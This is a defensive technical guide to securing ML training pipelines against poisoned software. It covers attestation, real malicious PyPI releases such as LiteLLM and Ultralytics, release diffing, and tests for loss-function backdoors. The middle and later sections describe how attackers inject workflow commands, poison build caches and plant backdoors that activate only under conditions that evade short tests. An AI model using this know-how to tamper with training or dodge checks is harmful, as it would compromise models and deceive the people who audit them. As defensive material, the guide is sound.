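Tan and colleagues have not yet measured the gate's speed or how many attacks it catches. Their planned tests include a copy of the torchtriton attack, real malicious files from Hugging Face and models with backdoors. They acknowledge that the gate may not detect a subtle backdoor.

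### The time between checking and running

A launch program might hash PyTorch's files at 9:00 and start Python at 9:01. Python then opens the files by name and reads them again. If somebody replaces a file in that minute, the altered file runs even though the original passed the check. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

During training, the gap can last much longer than a minute. Python loads some packages only when the code first needs them, which may be hours into a run. Some set-ups also start new worker processes for each pass over the data, and these may read packages from disk again. If a job stops and resumes from a saved checkpoint on another server, the earlier checks don't cover that server's driver.

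Read-only files close most of this gap, although Docker's `--read-only` option doesn't stop a server administrator from changing the underlying files. Two Linux features, fs-verity and dm-verity, also check files as programs read them. With fs-verity, the kernel compares each block of a file with a stored tree of hashes and returns an error if the block has changed. An attacker could still put a different file under the same name, so the launch program has to check which file it is using. dm-verity protects a whole disk image, including the file names.

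Both features depend on the kernel, so an administrator who can load a different kernel or start the container from another disk can bypass them. They also don't protect code once it is in memory.

### Why a process can't check itself

The training script could instead import PyTorch and then compare the loaded code with a trusted digest. Gao and colleagues reject this for Python because a compromised package in the same process can overwrite the check or its digests.

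They consider a separate program that inspects the process's memory, but call this "overly complicated". The objection is reasonable because the program would need a detailed model of normal memory, since Python stores its objects at different addresses in each run and some harmless packages replace PyTorch functions on purpose.

That argument applies to checks made after untrusted code has started. It doesn't rule out having another machine run the check before Python starts, with the files kept read-only. A malicious package can't alter that check, because the package hasn't run yet.

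Such a check only ensures that the run starts with the software the team approved, so it can't catch a malicious release of fsspec that is already on the list.

### Measuring software with hardware

A launch program that requests file digests from a server relies on the server's operating system, which could send false digests if it has been altered. With a trusted execution environment, the processor can provide the evidence instead.

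Intel's version, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine from the server's own operating system and administrators. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how it produces a report. The TDX software measures the virtual machine's components as the server creates it. When the virtual machine requests a report, the processor authenticates these measurements, and a separate protected program signs them. The verifier then compares them with the expected values. The verifier can also send a fresh random number to include in the report, to make sure that nobody is replaying an old report.

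The hardware doesn't automatically measure the classifier's container, which starts later. Software inside the virtual machine has to hash the container image and add the digest to a special register before starting it. The register never stores a digest directly. It combines each new digest with its old value:

new value = hash(old value, digest of the next component)

Software can't set the register to a value of its choice, so a component that has been recorded can't erase its own entry. But the record is complete only if each component measures the next one before running it.

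The team can also use the report to enforce its rule. It encrypts the training photographs, and a key server releases the decryption key only to a machine with the expected measurements. A machine with an altered kernel or container then can't read the photographs, even if somebody bypasses the launch program.

### Changes after the measurement

The report describes the software as it was at the start. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that existing systems of this kind don't detect attacks that change a program's behaviour while it runs. For example, an attacker could exploit a bug in PyTorch to replace a model's parameters after the measurement. TDX also provides no barriers inside the virtual machine, so malicious code there can interfere with any unprotected program.

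The EVOLVE system adds a monitor by changing the program during compilation, so that most memory writes, and calls whose destination isn't fixed in advance, go through the monitor first. If code from outside the requested operation writes to the output, the monitor marks the run as invalid. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with a simple neural network.

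Chantasantitam and colleagues built EVOLVE for using finished models, not for training. It would also be a poor defence against a malicious dependency. Its monitor treats shared library code as part of the operation that uses it, so a poisoned library that changes the loss would probably count as authorised.

### Coverage on GPUs and across many machines

Measuring the main processor's software isn't enough for the classifier, because the GPU does most of the calculations. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can join the protected environment. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that covers the virtual machine, the GPU's memory and the connection between them. In a server with several GPUs, it also covers the links between the GPUs. The verifier receives a TDX report on the virtual machine and a separate report on each GPU's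 state.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also from 2026, describes the technology as unsuitable for more than one GPU. It relies on an earlier assessment and concentrates on NVIDIA's previous generation, the H100, so the Blackwell paper is the better guide to newer servers. Its caution about frontier training runs still matters, because they use hundreds or thousands of GPUs, and protected links inside one server don't protect a whole cluster.

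For a cluster, the launch program has to check a report from every server before any of them joins the run. Every replacement server needs the same check. The servers also have to encrypt their traffic with keys tied to those reports, or an unmeasured machine could send false gradients to the others. A team that rents a single server avoids most of this work.

The published overheads are low but mostly concern running finished models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for an 8-billion-parameter language model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. Training moves data differently, so the team should time its own job before relying on these figures.

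Many rented GPUs lack this protection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a way to use them safely for training with a mathematical privacy guarantee. The model's state and the random numbers stay in a trusted environment on the main processor. The untrusted GPU calculates the gradients, and the trusted environment recalculates a random sample of them to check the results.

Recalculating a random sample of batches in a trusted environment could also reveal some backdoor attacks. If altered GPU software changes a share *f* of the batches and the team recalculates *n* random ones, the chance of including at least one altered batch is about 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For an attack on 10% of the batches, as in the earlier film-review example, recalculating 30 batches gives a 96% chance. But GPUs round numbers slightly differently, so the check has to tolerate small differences, and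 a careful attacker might keep the changes within that tolerance. The check also doesn't help if the trusted environment runs the same poisoned code.

Cryptographic proofs can replace trusted hardware in principle, but they are too slow for the classifier. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite overheads of 518 to 4,200 times the normal training time even for logistic regression, a very simple model.

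### At the start or continuously

A check at the start adds little overhead and can stop an altered file from running. Continuous checks can also catch later changes, but they slow the run. Spoczynski and colleagues suggest full checks at critical stages and lighter ones in between.

The classifier's launch program should run the full check when the job starts, resumes from a checkpoint or moves to another server, and should compare the files again when the job ends. The final comparison catches an attacker who changed PyTorch during the run and left the altered file in place, but not one who restored the original. Making the files read-only is better protection against both attackers.

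### Blocking or warning

Warnings are useful while the team is still correcting its list, because people will soon stop supporting a rule that blocks half the jobs. Once the list is correct, a wrong digest or an invalid signature should always block the run. The team chose the exact file in advance, so there is no harmless reason to continue with a different one.

Missing evidence is different, since many genuine packages have no build attestation. Quarantining a package that lacks one is a good compromise. A named person then examines it, records the reason for accepting it and sets a date for another review. The signed record of the run should list any packages accepted this way.

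Like the admission controller described earlier, the launch program should block jobs when the verification service is unavailable. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass the checks by disabling the service.

### Who holds the signing key

A signed record is only as reliable as the protection of the key. The systems described here put it in different places:

| Key holder | Used in | Main weakness |
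|---|---|---|
| The component's creator | VAMP | A dishonest creator, or a thief with the key, can sign false records |
| The GPU that holds the model | Sentry, when a publisher signs a model | Malicious code in the same job may be able to copy the key |
| A trusted execution environment | Atlas | Malicious code in the same environment may get a false record signed |
| A build or launch service, with a short-lived certificate | *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, through Sigstore | Anyone who controls the service's account can sign |

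The classifier's training process should never have the signing key, because every package in that process could read it. The launch program can sign on its separate machine instead. It should build the record from its own checks and accept only the finished model from the training server, because a poisoned run could return a false list of components.

The people who edit the training code should not be able to change the launch program or approve their own additions to the list.

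## When a malicious release comes through the genuine publisher's channel

Malicious software can pass every check described so far if it comes through the real publisher's channel. An attacker who controls the publisher's account, keys or build system can release a file with a correct digest, a valid signature and even a truthful attestation. Attackers have done this to several AI packages since December 2024.

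A lock file still gives some protection. As with torchtriton, it failed to protect against the malicious releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework in November 2026 only if somebody updated it while those releases were online. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* claims that lock files would not have helped, but Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* lists as affected only the people who installed the new versions during that time, either explicitly or through a loose requirement such as "1.26 or later".

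### Ultralytics

Ultralytics is a Python package for training and running image-recognition models, so the image classifier's team might well have used it. In December 2024, an attacker published four malicious versions in two rounds. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) describes how these versions installed XMRig, a program that uses the victim's machine to mine cryptocurrency.

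The first round began with the project's automated workflows on GitHub. Some workflows run with the project's permissions whenever an outsider proposes a change. If one of these workflows copies text the outsider wrote, such as a branch name, into a command, the outsider can use that text to run their own commands. Snyk's *Malicious release of elementary-data PyPI package steals cloud credentials* attributes the Ultralytics attack to this weakness.

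The attacker used it to poison the build cache, which stores files from earlier builds for later builds to reuse. When the project next made a release, its workflow built the package with the poisoned files and uploaded it to PyPI. Version 8.3.41 appeared at 20:51 UTC on 4 December and stayed online until 09:15 the next morning, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). Version 8.3.42 followed three and a half hours later and was online for an hour.

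Ultralytics used trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a named workflow in a named repository. When the workflow runs, GitHub confirms the workflow's identity to PyPI, and PyPI issues it a short-lived upload token, so the project doesn't have to store a permanent one. The workflow also produced publish attestations, which recorded where each upload came from.

These attestations helped investigators during the attack. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that they showed the first malicious versions had been published through the project's usual workflow, not with a stolen token. The malicious code therefore had to have been in the source repository or entered during the build, and further investigation led to the cache.

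The attestations could not show that the package was safe. The workflow computed the package's digest after the build, when the malicious code was already inside, and the attestation linked that digest to the right repository and workflow. A user who checked it before installing 8.3.41 would have found nothing wrong. Ultralytics' chief executive said the attack seemed to have "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". According to Socket, a software security company, William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build PyPI's attestations, replied that the attestations were valid and blamed the project's build practices. The evidence supports Woodruff, since a publish attestation identifies the uploader and does not cover the cache.

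On 7 December, the attacker uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly to PyPI. This time they used a permanent token that the workflow could still read, possibly left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. PyPI accepts both methods for the same project, so adopting trusted publishing does not disable existing tokens.

These two versions had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository. A user's installer could have rejected them with a rule that refuses a release without attestations if the project's releases normally have them. Version 8.3.45 stayed online for about eight hours. PyPI expected such attacks to become less effective once installation tools check attestations. Until pip does so, the team has to apply the rule itself when it updates the lock file.

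### How the attacks compare

The times below run from upload to removal. Each malicious file matched the digest PyPI supplied for it, so the digest check passed every time.

| Release | Entry point | Time online | Harm | Other checks that passed | Check that would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, December 2024 | Project's workflow and build cache | 12 h 24 min; 1 h | Cryptocurrency mining | Publish attestation | Comparison with the source code |
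| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, December 2024 | Unrevoked PyPI token | About 8 h for 8.3.45 | Cryptocurrency mining | Genuine project name and account | Rule that requires an attestation |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, March 2026 | PyPI token stolen through Trivy | 2 h 32 min | Stolen credentials | Genuine project name and account | Comparison with the source code |
| elementary-data 0.23.3, April 2026 | Commands injected into a workflow | 11 h 25 min | Stolen credentials | Signed commit, genuine build pipeline | Check that the commit belongs to the main branch |
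| LiteLLM 1.107.0, October 2026 | Stolen GitHub tokens, one of them an owner's | 1 h 44 min on PyPI; 2 h 34 min as Docker images | Stolen credentials, remote control | Signature, approval by a second account | Exact check of the source repository's name |
| Agent Framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, November 2026 | Publishing access, obtained in an unknown way | 31 min; about 8 min | Stolen credentials | Genuine project name and account | Comparison with the previous release |

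PyTorch Lightning, a training framework built on PyTorch, also had malicious releases in April 2026, versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. Neither version should be in any team's lock file, mirror or container image.

#### LiteLLM in March

LiteLLM is a library for sending requests to many language models. Attackers obtained its PyPI token through the compromised Trivy scanner and published two malicious versions, which people and automated systems downloaded more than 119,000 times, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the malicious code was not in the project's GitHub repository. A few days later, the same kind of attack hit the telecommunications package telnyx, and the malicious code stayed online for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

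#### elementary-data

elementary-data monitors the quality of data, and a team might use it to prepare training examples. The attacker injected commands into one of its workflows and so gained the use of the temporary access token that GitHub gives each workflow run. With that token, the attacker created a signed release commit and started the project's normal publishing pipeline on it, without changing the main branch or proposing a change for review, as StepSecurity, another security company, found. heise online's *Script Injection and Data Theft* gives the times, which put the package online for nearly half a day.

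#### LiteLLM in October

Defenders can learn the most from the second LiteLLM attack because the project had tightened its release process after the first. It had adopted trusted publishing, signed its images and restricted publishing to an account tied to one office laptop (IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*).

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a configuration file committed to a public repository in May. The file contained the master key to an experimental system for running coding agents. Staff quickly removed the file and marked its keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October, the attacker used it to enter the system and found a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. Over the following days, the attacker used this token to steal two engineers' tokens.

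The attacker then pointed the release process at a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, whose name differs from the genuine BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen. The process built, signed and published the malicious code. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the build record for the container image contained the false name. A person could easily miss the hyphen, but a program checking for an exact match with the expected name would have rejected the image.

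Early reports, including that one, suspected a recently patched vulnerability as the way in. Wang's later account corrects this.

#### Agent Framework

Agent Framework is Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. PyPI quarantined the first malicious version after 31 minutes, and two minutes later the attacker uploaded a second. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates from the package's usual download rate that the two versions could have had a total of about 150 downloads, but the real number is unknown.

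Microsoft said it had made some repositories private while it investigated (Infobae, *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub*, 2026). At the end of November, the company still couldn't say when it would reopen the framework's repository, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. No public report explains how the attacker got publishing access, so we can't tell which of the publisher's defences failed.

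### Which attacks reached Docker images

The attackers behind the malicious elementary-data release and the October LiteLLM release also published malicious container images. The elementary-data image appeared four minutes after the package, under the tags "0.23.3" and "latest". The LiteLLM image had the tags "v1.107.0", "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable". LiteLLM had made its Docker tags unchangeable after March, but that rule evidently didn't cover tags like "latest", which have to move with every release.

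The malicious LiteLLM images stayed online almost an hour longer than the package because the company first had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry. A job that requested an earlier image by digest would not have received the malicious one.

The reports on Ultralytics, the March LiteLLM releases and Agent Framework don't mention altered container images from the publisher, but a team could still have built the malicious package into its own image. Aikido warns that any container build that freshly downloaded Agent Framework during those 45 minutes ran the malicious code with all the access the build had. The finished image would also contain the package, and the team might then sign it.

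### Stolen credentials and altered models

All the attacks in the table except Ultralytics stole credentials. So did the malicious versions of durabletask and mistralai in May 2026, and of mrmustard, a scientific package, seen in July. There seems to be no documented case of a malicious package release that altered the models its users were training. The closest known case is the alleged tampering at ByteDance, which involved an insider rather than a publisher.

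This record doesn't show that models are safe. The October LiteLLM release installed tools for running more code remotely, so the attacker could have changed anything the infected account could write to. Malware scanners also find credential theft more easily than the in-memory overwrites described earlier. Even the March attack on LiteLLM came to light because the package crashed inside a code editor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*. A payload that didn't cause a crash might have gone undetected for much longer.

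Software poisoning can also begin with stolen credentials. The Trivy attack led to the LiteLLM and telnyx releases within days. The SANS Internet Storm Center reports that in May, attackers used credentials from TanStack packages to publish a malicious code editor extension, through which they broke into GitHub. The data stolen through LiteLLM in March was enough to supply many such attacks. Analysts later linked a 153-gigabyte archive of it to 2,488 corporate domains.

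### Short-lived publishing credentials

With trusted publishing, there is no permanent upload token to steal. This would have made the March attack on LiteLLM much harder, because the token taken through Trivy would probably have expired before anyone could use it. The same is true of the attack on pantheon-agents, another AI package, in which the attacker used a stolen permanent token while the source repository stayed clean (Averlon).

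Trusted publishing brings this benefit only if the project also revokes its old tokens, as the second round of the Ultralytics attack shows. It also doesn't help if the attacker can run commands inside the trusted workflow. The elementary-data attacker needed the workflow's temporary token for only a few minutes, and in October the LiteLLM attacker started a genuine release.

In June 2026, attackers compromised 73 open-source packages from Microsoft's official repositories, according to IlSoftware.it's *Nuovo allarme sicurezza*. They targeted the identity tokens that build services use to obtain attestations, and the resulting packages passed the usual provenance checks.

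The classifier's team can't control how PyTorch or OpenCV publishes packages, but it can prefer projects that use trusted publishing and record which ones do. If one of those projects releases a version without an attestation, the team should hold that version back. In May 2026, an attacker uploaded three versions of Microsoft's durabletask within 35 minutes, and none had a matching tag, release or build run on GitHub (StepSecurity). Comparing the package index with the repository would have exposed all three, even without attestations.

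The team should use short-lived credentials for its own uploads too. The service that builds the container image can get permission for a single upload to the registry, so it doesn't need a stored key.

### Approval by a second person

In October, LiteLLM's release process required two people. The attacker had stolen three people's tokens, and used one account to start the release and another to approve it. Before that week, only the account on the office laptop could approve releases, but the team had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often.

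The stricter rule might not have helped because, as Wang acknowledges, someone with the owner's token could have switched it off. The repository that controls releases already had strict approval rules, and the attacker first tried and failed to get a malicious change accepted there. They then used the owner's token to disable the restrictions and push the change directly. This left clearer traces in the logs, but nobody reacted in time.

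Requiring a second person to approve each release protects against an attacker who controls one ordinary account. It might also have stopped the malicious release of elementary-data 0.23.3, in which the attacker controlled a workflow but, as far as the reports show, no maintainer's account. PyPI recommends that publishers turn on GitHub's option to hold each upload until somebody reviews it.

To make approval stronger, the team has to prevent anyone with a stolen token from approving a release. The GitHub tokens in the LiteLLM attack were proof of a login that had already passed two-factor authentication, so GitHub didn't ask for the second factor again. The approver should confirm each release on a physical security key, outside the system that holds the tokens. The organisation's owner account should not be used day to day, and any change to the approval rules should alert several people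 and block releases until one of them has investigated.

The team should also send its logs to a separate system. In the October attack, someone used the third engineer's account to delete the workflow records.

### A waiting period before new releases

A team can avoid most short-lived malicious releases by refusing any package that appeared in the last few days. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown and gives three days as an example. In the installer uv, the setting looks like this:

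```
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"
```

PyPI announced that pip 26.1 would add an equivalent setting, `uploaded-prior-to = P3D`. The team should use it on the machine that makes the lock file, because new versions enter there. The setting relies on the index's upload times, so the team also has to confirm that its private index passes on the original times.

The confirmed exposure times show how long the wait would have to be. "Yes" means that PyPI or the publisher removed the release before the waiting period ended:

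| Release | Time online | 3-hour wait | 12-hour wait | 1-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework 1.26.1 | 31 min | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, PyPI | 1 h 44 min | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 2 h 32 min | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| telnyx | 3 h 42 min | No | Yes | Yes |
| elementary-data 0.23.3 | 11 h 25 min | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | 12 h 24 min | No | No | Yes |

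A 12-hour wait would have been 24 minutes too short for the Ultralytics release. One day would have been enough for every release in the table, and three days leaves a margin for slower detection.

Without a waiting period, the risk depends on how often the team installs the newest versions. A team that updates its lock file once, at a random moment in the week of an attack, has a 2.5 in 168 chance (about 1.5%) of doing so while the March LiteLLM releases are online. For elementary-data, the chance is nearly 7%. A build service that fetches the latest versions many times a day is almost certain to install a malicious release. PyPI compared the number of downloads during the attack with the usual weekly total and estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version this way.

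#### The cost in delayed fixes

The rule can also delay security fixes. Suppose the team updates its lock file every Monday and accepts only releases that are at least three days old. A fix released on Tuesday is about six days old by the next update, so the rule doesn't delay it. A fix released on Saturday is only about two days old on Monday, so it has to wait another week.

If fixes appear evenly through the week, three in seven miss the next update and are installed seven days late. The average delay is therefore 3/7 × 7, or three days per fix. For 20 security fixes a year, this adds 60 days of running software with a known flaw, though some of those days may overlap. A one-day wait would add 20 days and would still have blocked every release in the table.

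The delay matters most for flaws that outsiders can reach. The classifier's team decodes photographs from strangers, so it should install a fix for an image decoder immediately, but it can delay a fix for a web server that the training run never starts.

Dependabot and Renovate, two common tools for updating dependencies, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. Such an exception should depend on a published vulnerability record, not the release notes, because an attacker with the publisher's account can write anything in the notes. Someone should also compare the urgent release with the previous version before the team installs it.

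#### When waiting doesn't help

A waiting period works only if somebody else finds the problem before it ends. PyPI relies on security researchers who scan new uploads, and it quarantined telnyx automatically after reports from people it trusts. Those researchers don't need ordinary users to install the package first, so waiting can still work if many teams do it. But some discoveries, like the crash that exposed the March attack on LiteLLM, depend on early users.

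The xz backdoor went unnoticed for about a month, so a wait of one or three days would not have stopped it. A package that quietly alters models could go undetected for even longer. Waiting therefore protects well against the credential thieves of 2026, but much less against a patient attacker who wants to poison a model.

### Comparing a release with its predecessor and its source

Several of the malicious releases contained only small, conspicuous changes. elementary-data 0.23.3 added one file, `elementary.pth` (Chainguard). The second Agent Framework release contained a 23-byte file, `af_runtime_diag.pth`, whose only line loaded the malicious code. Both are start-up files of the kind described earlier, which the two LiteLLM attacks also used.

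The team can have a program unpack the old and new wheels without installing them and list the differences. It should stop the update if it finds:

- a new `.pth` or `sitecustomize.py` file
- a new compiled file, or one that no longer matches an independent build
- code that isn't in the project's source at the release commit
- a release commit that isn't on the project's main branch

The first rule alone would have caught elementary-data, Agent Framework 1.26.2 and the October LiteLLM release. It would have missed LiteLLM 1.82.7, because the attackers changed an existing file that ran on import. They used the same method in mistralai 2.4.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Mistral AI and TanStack packages may have exposed GitHub, cloud*. The comparison with the source would have caught LiteLLM 1.82.7.

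A team that compares a release with its source code should take the repository's address from its own inventory, not from the release's build record. The build record for LiteLLM 1.107.0 named the attacker's repository, so a program that followed it would have compared the malicious code with itself. A comparison with the 1.107.0 tag in the genuine repository would have revealed the difference, because that tag didn't contain the malicious code.

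The work of comparing versions grows with the number of updates, so it helps to skip updates the team doesn't need. A new version of PyTorch changes thousands of lines, and nobody on a small team can judge all of them. An attacker who hides a change to the loss calculation among them has a good chance of getting past a reviewer. The comparison is most useful for small dependencies, which normally change little between versions.

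Malicious code can also be hard to read. LiteLLM 1.107.0 came in seven builds for different systems and contained compiled malware. A reviewer could see that the compiled file was new but not what it did. A new compiled file with no explanation is reason enough to reject a release, since publishers normally explain compiled code when they add it.

### Training without internet access or long-lived secrets

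The remaining defence is to limit what a malicious package can do once it gets through. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder, quoted in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), recommends installing packages from an internal mirror, deleting build environments after each job, making credentials expire within an hour and blocking connections to all unapproved addresses.

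The classifier's training server should hold only the photographs, the container image and a folder for the results. The launch program can collect the finished model, so the server doesn't need a key for uploading it. Keys for GitHub, PyPI and the image registry should never be on the server.

Malicious code can steal secrets even when they are kept out of the training process. The malicious Agent Framework code read environment variables, where many programs keep their keys, from up to 300 other processes. It also copied credential files for Docker, Git, pip and Hugging Face. A job that shares a server with other projects can therefore expose their secrets too, if it has permission to read them.

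Removing stored keys isn't enough either, because cloud providers can give a server its own identity, which lets programs on that server request new access tokens from an internal address. The Agent Framework code tried to do this, although Help Net Security reports no confirmation that it obtained any tokens. The team should give the training server no such identity, or one that can only read the photographs. A firewall that blocks internet access may still allow requests to the internal address, so the team has to test this separately.

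Blocking outgoing connections would have kept the stolen data on the server in all these credential thefts, provided the block also covered DNS, which the torchtriton package used. It also stops malicious packages from downloading their main program later. For instance, mistralai 2.4.6 downloaded a second program when a user imported the package.

These restrictions have to cover the machines that update the lock file and build the image too, because they handle new packages before the training server does. Both machines usually need internet access, but they should be able to reach only the private index and the other addresses on an approved list. The build should receive permission to upload the image only after all the package code has finished running.

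A training job like the classifier's is easy to isolate, because PyTorch needs no internet connection once the data and software are in place. Isolation is harder for teams that stream data from outside or send their results to an online dashboard, and stolen data could leave through any address they allow for this.

A server cut off from the network can still produce a poisoned model, because an altered loss function needs neither a connection nor a stolen key to plant a backdoor. The team then takes the backdoor off the server when it collects the model file.

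## Testing for poisoned software and repairing the damage

A team that can't rely on a publisher's signature can still check what the software does. It can run OpenCV and PyTorch on inputs with known correct results, repeat part of the training on other machines, or examine the finished model. All of these methods miss some alterations, so the team also needs a repair plan in case it learns that a package it has used for months was malicious.

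### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the team runs a fixed input through the software and compares the result with a stored value. The 4-by-4 grid from the resizing example can serve as an input for OpenCV, because the result shows whether the library averages pixels or picks single ones.

The team should also decode some JPEG photographs, because an altered decoder could draw a trigger without changing the resizing code. Genuine decoders can differ by a level or two out of 255, so the test should allow a small difference at each pixel. A limit on the average difference could miss a trigger, because turning one black pixel white in a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels changes the average by only 0.005 levels. An altered decoder may also alter images of only one class, which it could recognise from the folder name, so the test images should be in folders named like the real ones.

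Tests need to check the value of the loss as well as its shape. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that popular PyTorch projects checked only the shape, which their blind backdoor leaves unchanged.

Suppose the test batch has two photographs, and the model gives their correct classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, is the average of the negative logarithms:

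loss = (−ln 0.8 − ln 0.5) / 2 = (0.22314 + 0.69315) / 2 = 0.45815

Anyone can work this out on a calculator, so the stored value doesn't depend on PyTorch or its publisher. With a tolerance of 0.0001, three invented results would look like this:

| Software | Loss | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, on a different GPU | 0.45816 | 0.00001 | Pass |
| Altered, with weights of 0.9 for the main task and 0.1 for the backdoor | 0.64259 | 0.18444 | Fail |
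| Altered, but not yet active | 0.45815 | 0 | Pass |

The middle row assumes a backdoor loss of 2.30259, which means that the model gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.1.

The altered code would have passed a test with a tolerance of 0.2. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *CertiSum* that tests with a tolerance could accept many incorrect kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. The team should therefore run clean software many times on its own GPUs and set the tolerance just above the largest difference it sees.

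Altered code could return the right loss but pass the wrong gradients to the optimiser, so the test should also compare the gradients with their known values. For each photograph, the gradient for the correct class's score (the model's output before it becomes a probability) is that class's probability minus 1, divided by the number of photographs. In the example, the two gradients are −0.1 and −0.25.

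### Alterations that wait

The third result in the table is the hardest problem for these tests. In one ImageNet experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made the attack start only when the loss fell below 2. An untrained model with 1,000 classes has a loss of about 6.9, so a test that uses one would never activate the backdoor code. The example above, with a loss of 0.458, would activate it. The team should test with both an untrained and a trained model.

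A more careful version of the attack tracks the last 100 loss values and starts when they stop falling, so a single test batch won't trigger it. If the team repeats the same batch several hundred times without updating the model, the loss stays constant, which would probably trigger this version. But an attacker can choose conditions that no short test meets, such as a certain date or a dataset of more than 100,000 images.

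A better test uses the real training run. At every step, the training script saves the model's parameters, the next batch, the loss and the gradients. A clean machine then chooses a random selection of steps to keep, recalculates the loss and gradients from the saved parameters and batches, and compares them with the saved values. The altered code can't recognise this test by its images, because they are ordinary training images. It could detect the test if the script saved only the steps to be checked, so the script should save every step in the same way.

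### Trusted computational graphs

PyTorch records the operations that lead from a batch to its loss in a computational graph, which it uses to calculate the gradients. The blind backdoor needs an extra pass through the model, which adds a branch to the graph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore propose a trusted computational graph. An expert builds the graph with clean code, checks it and signs it, and the publisher distributes it with the model's code. During training, a program checks that the graph behind each loss exactly matches the signed one.

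The program has to compare them at every step because the attack works even if it changes only some steps. Counting the loss functions in the graph isn't enough, since the attacker's code can calculate a loss without calling the standard function.

The defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss calculation and can't tamper with the trusted graph. Under those conditions, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no efficient way to plant a backdoor while leaving the graph unchanged and the model accurate. They built a prototype that displays and compares graphs, but reported no detection rates.

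A malicious Python package can tamper with both the optimiser and the comparison program. An altered DataLoader would also escape detection, because it can add the trigger and change the labels before the model receives the batch, so the graph looks normal. The method is still useful against a change confined to the loss code. A team could run the comparison on the steps it replays on a clean machine, where the suspect packages can't interfere.

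### Retraining in an independent environment

Retraining the classifier in a separately built environment tests all the software at once. The team uses the same photographs, seed and settings for both runs and compares the resulting parameters. If only one environment contains the altered component, the parameters should differ.

Unfortunately, two clean runs can differ as well. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, for example:

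```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  →  100 + 0.4  →  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  →  100 + 0.8  →  101
```

A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions affects how the result is rounded. That order depends on the type of GPU, how many GPUs share the work and which kernel the framework selects. Some kernels add in a different order each time they run. Every training step builds on the rounded results of the previous one, and *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) notes that deep learning can be extremely sensitive to such rounding differences.

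#### Exact repetition and its cost

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that the "deterministic mode" in most frameworks makes a computation give the same result every time on one machine, but another type of GPU can still give a different result. Processors differ in the order in which they add numbers, in how they round a multiplication followed by an addition, in whether they treat extremely small numbers as zero, and in the random numbers they produce from the same seed.

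*Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a library from their company, Gensyn, that removes these differences by fixing the order of operations on all supported hardware. Donaghy and colleagues used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, and published the data, the code, a hash for each step and the full state of the model after every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer, even one with a different type of processor, and check that every bit matches. One person can't repeat the whole run, so the plan is for many people to check different steps.

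Open-1B trained 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than the same design in ordinary PyTorch, not counting the hashing after each step. Hashing reduced the speed on six servers from about 217,000 to 169,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second, so training there was about 6.7 times slower than in ordinary PyTorch.

*CertiSum* reports a much smaller slowdown for models that train with 4-bit numbers. These numbers have so few digits that the GPU's 32-bit sums are usually exact in any order. The software checks which sums are certain to be exact and recalculates the others with a slower, exact method. In 200-step tests on an 8-billion-parameter language model, AMD and NVIDIA GPUs produced identical results. Each training step took 11.8–60.5% longer with larger inputs and 15.4–77.3% longer with smaller ones.

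A matching replay proves only that the published software produces the published model. Everyone who checks Open-1B uses RepOps, which is proprietary. If somebody had altered RepOps, the original run and the replays could all produce a model with the same backdoor.

#### What the classifier's team can do

Exact repetition is easier for the classifier because it trains on a single server, although it uses neither 4-bit numbers nor RepOps. The team can rent a second server with the same type of GPU, turn on PyTorch's deterministic mode and use the same versions of all software. Rhyner and colleagues cite a system for large language models that repeats runs exactly on an unchanged set-up and takes only 2% longer.

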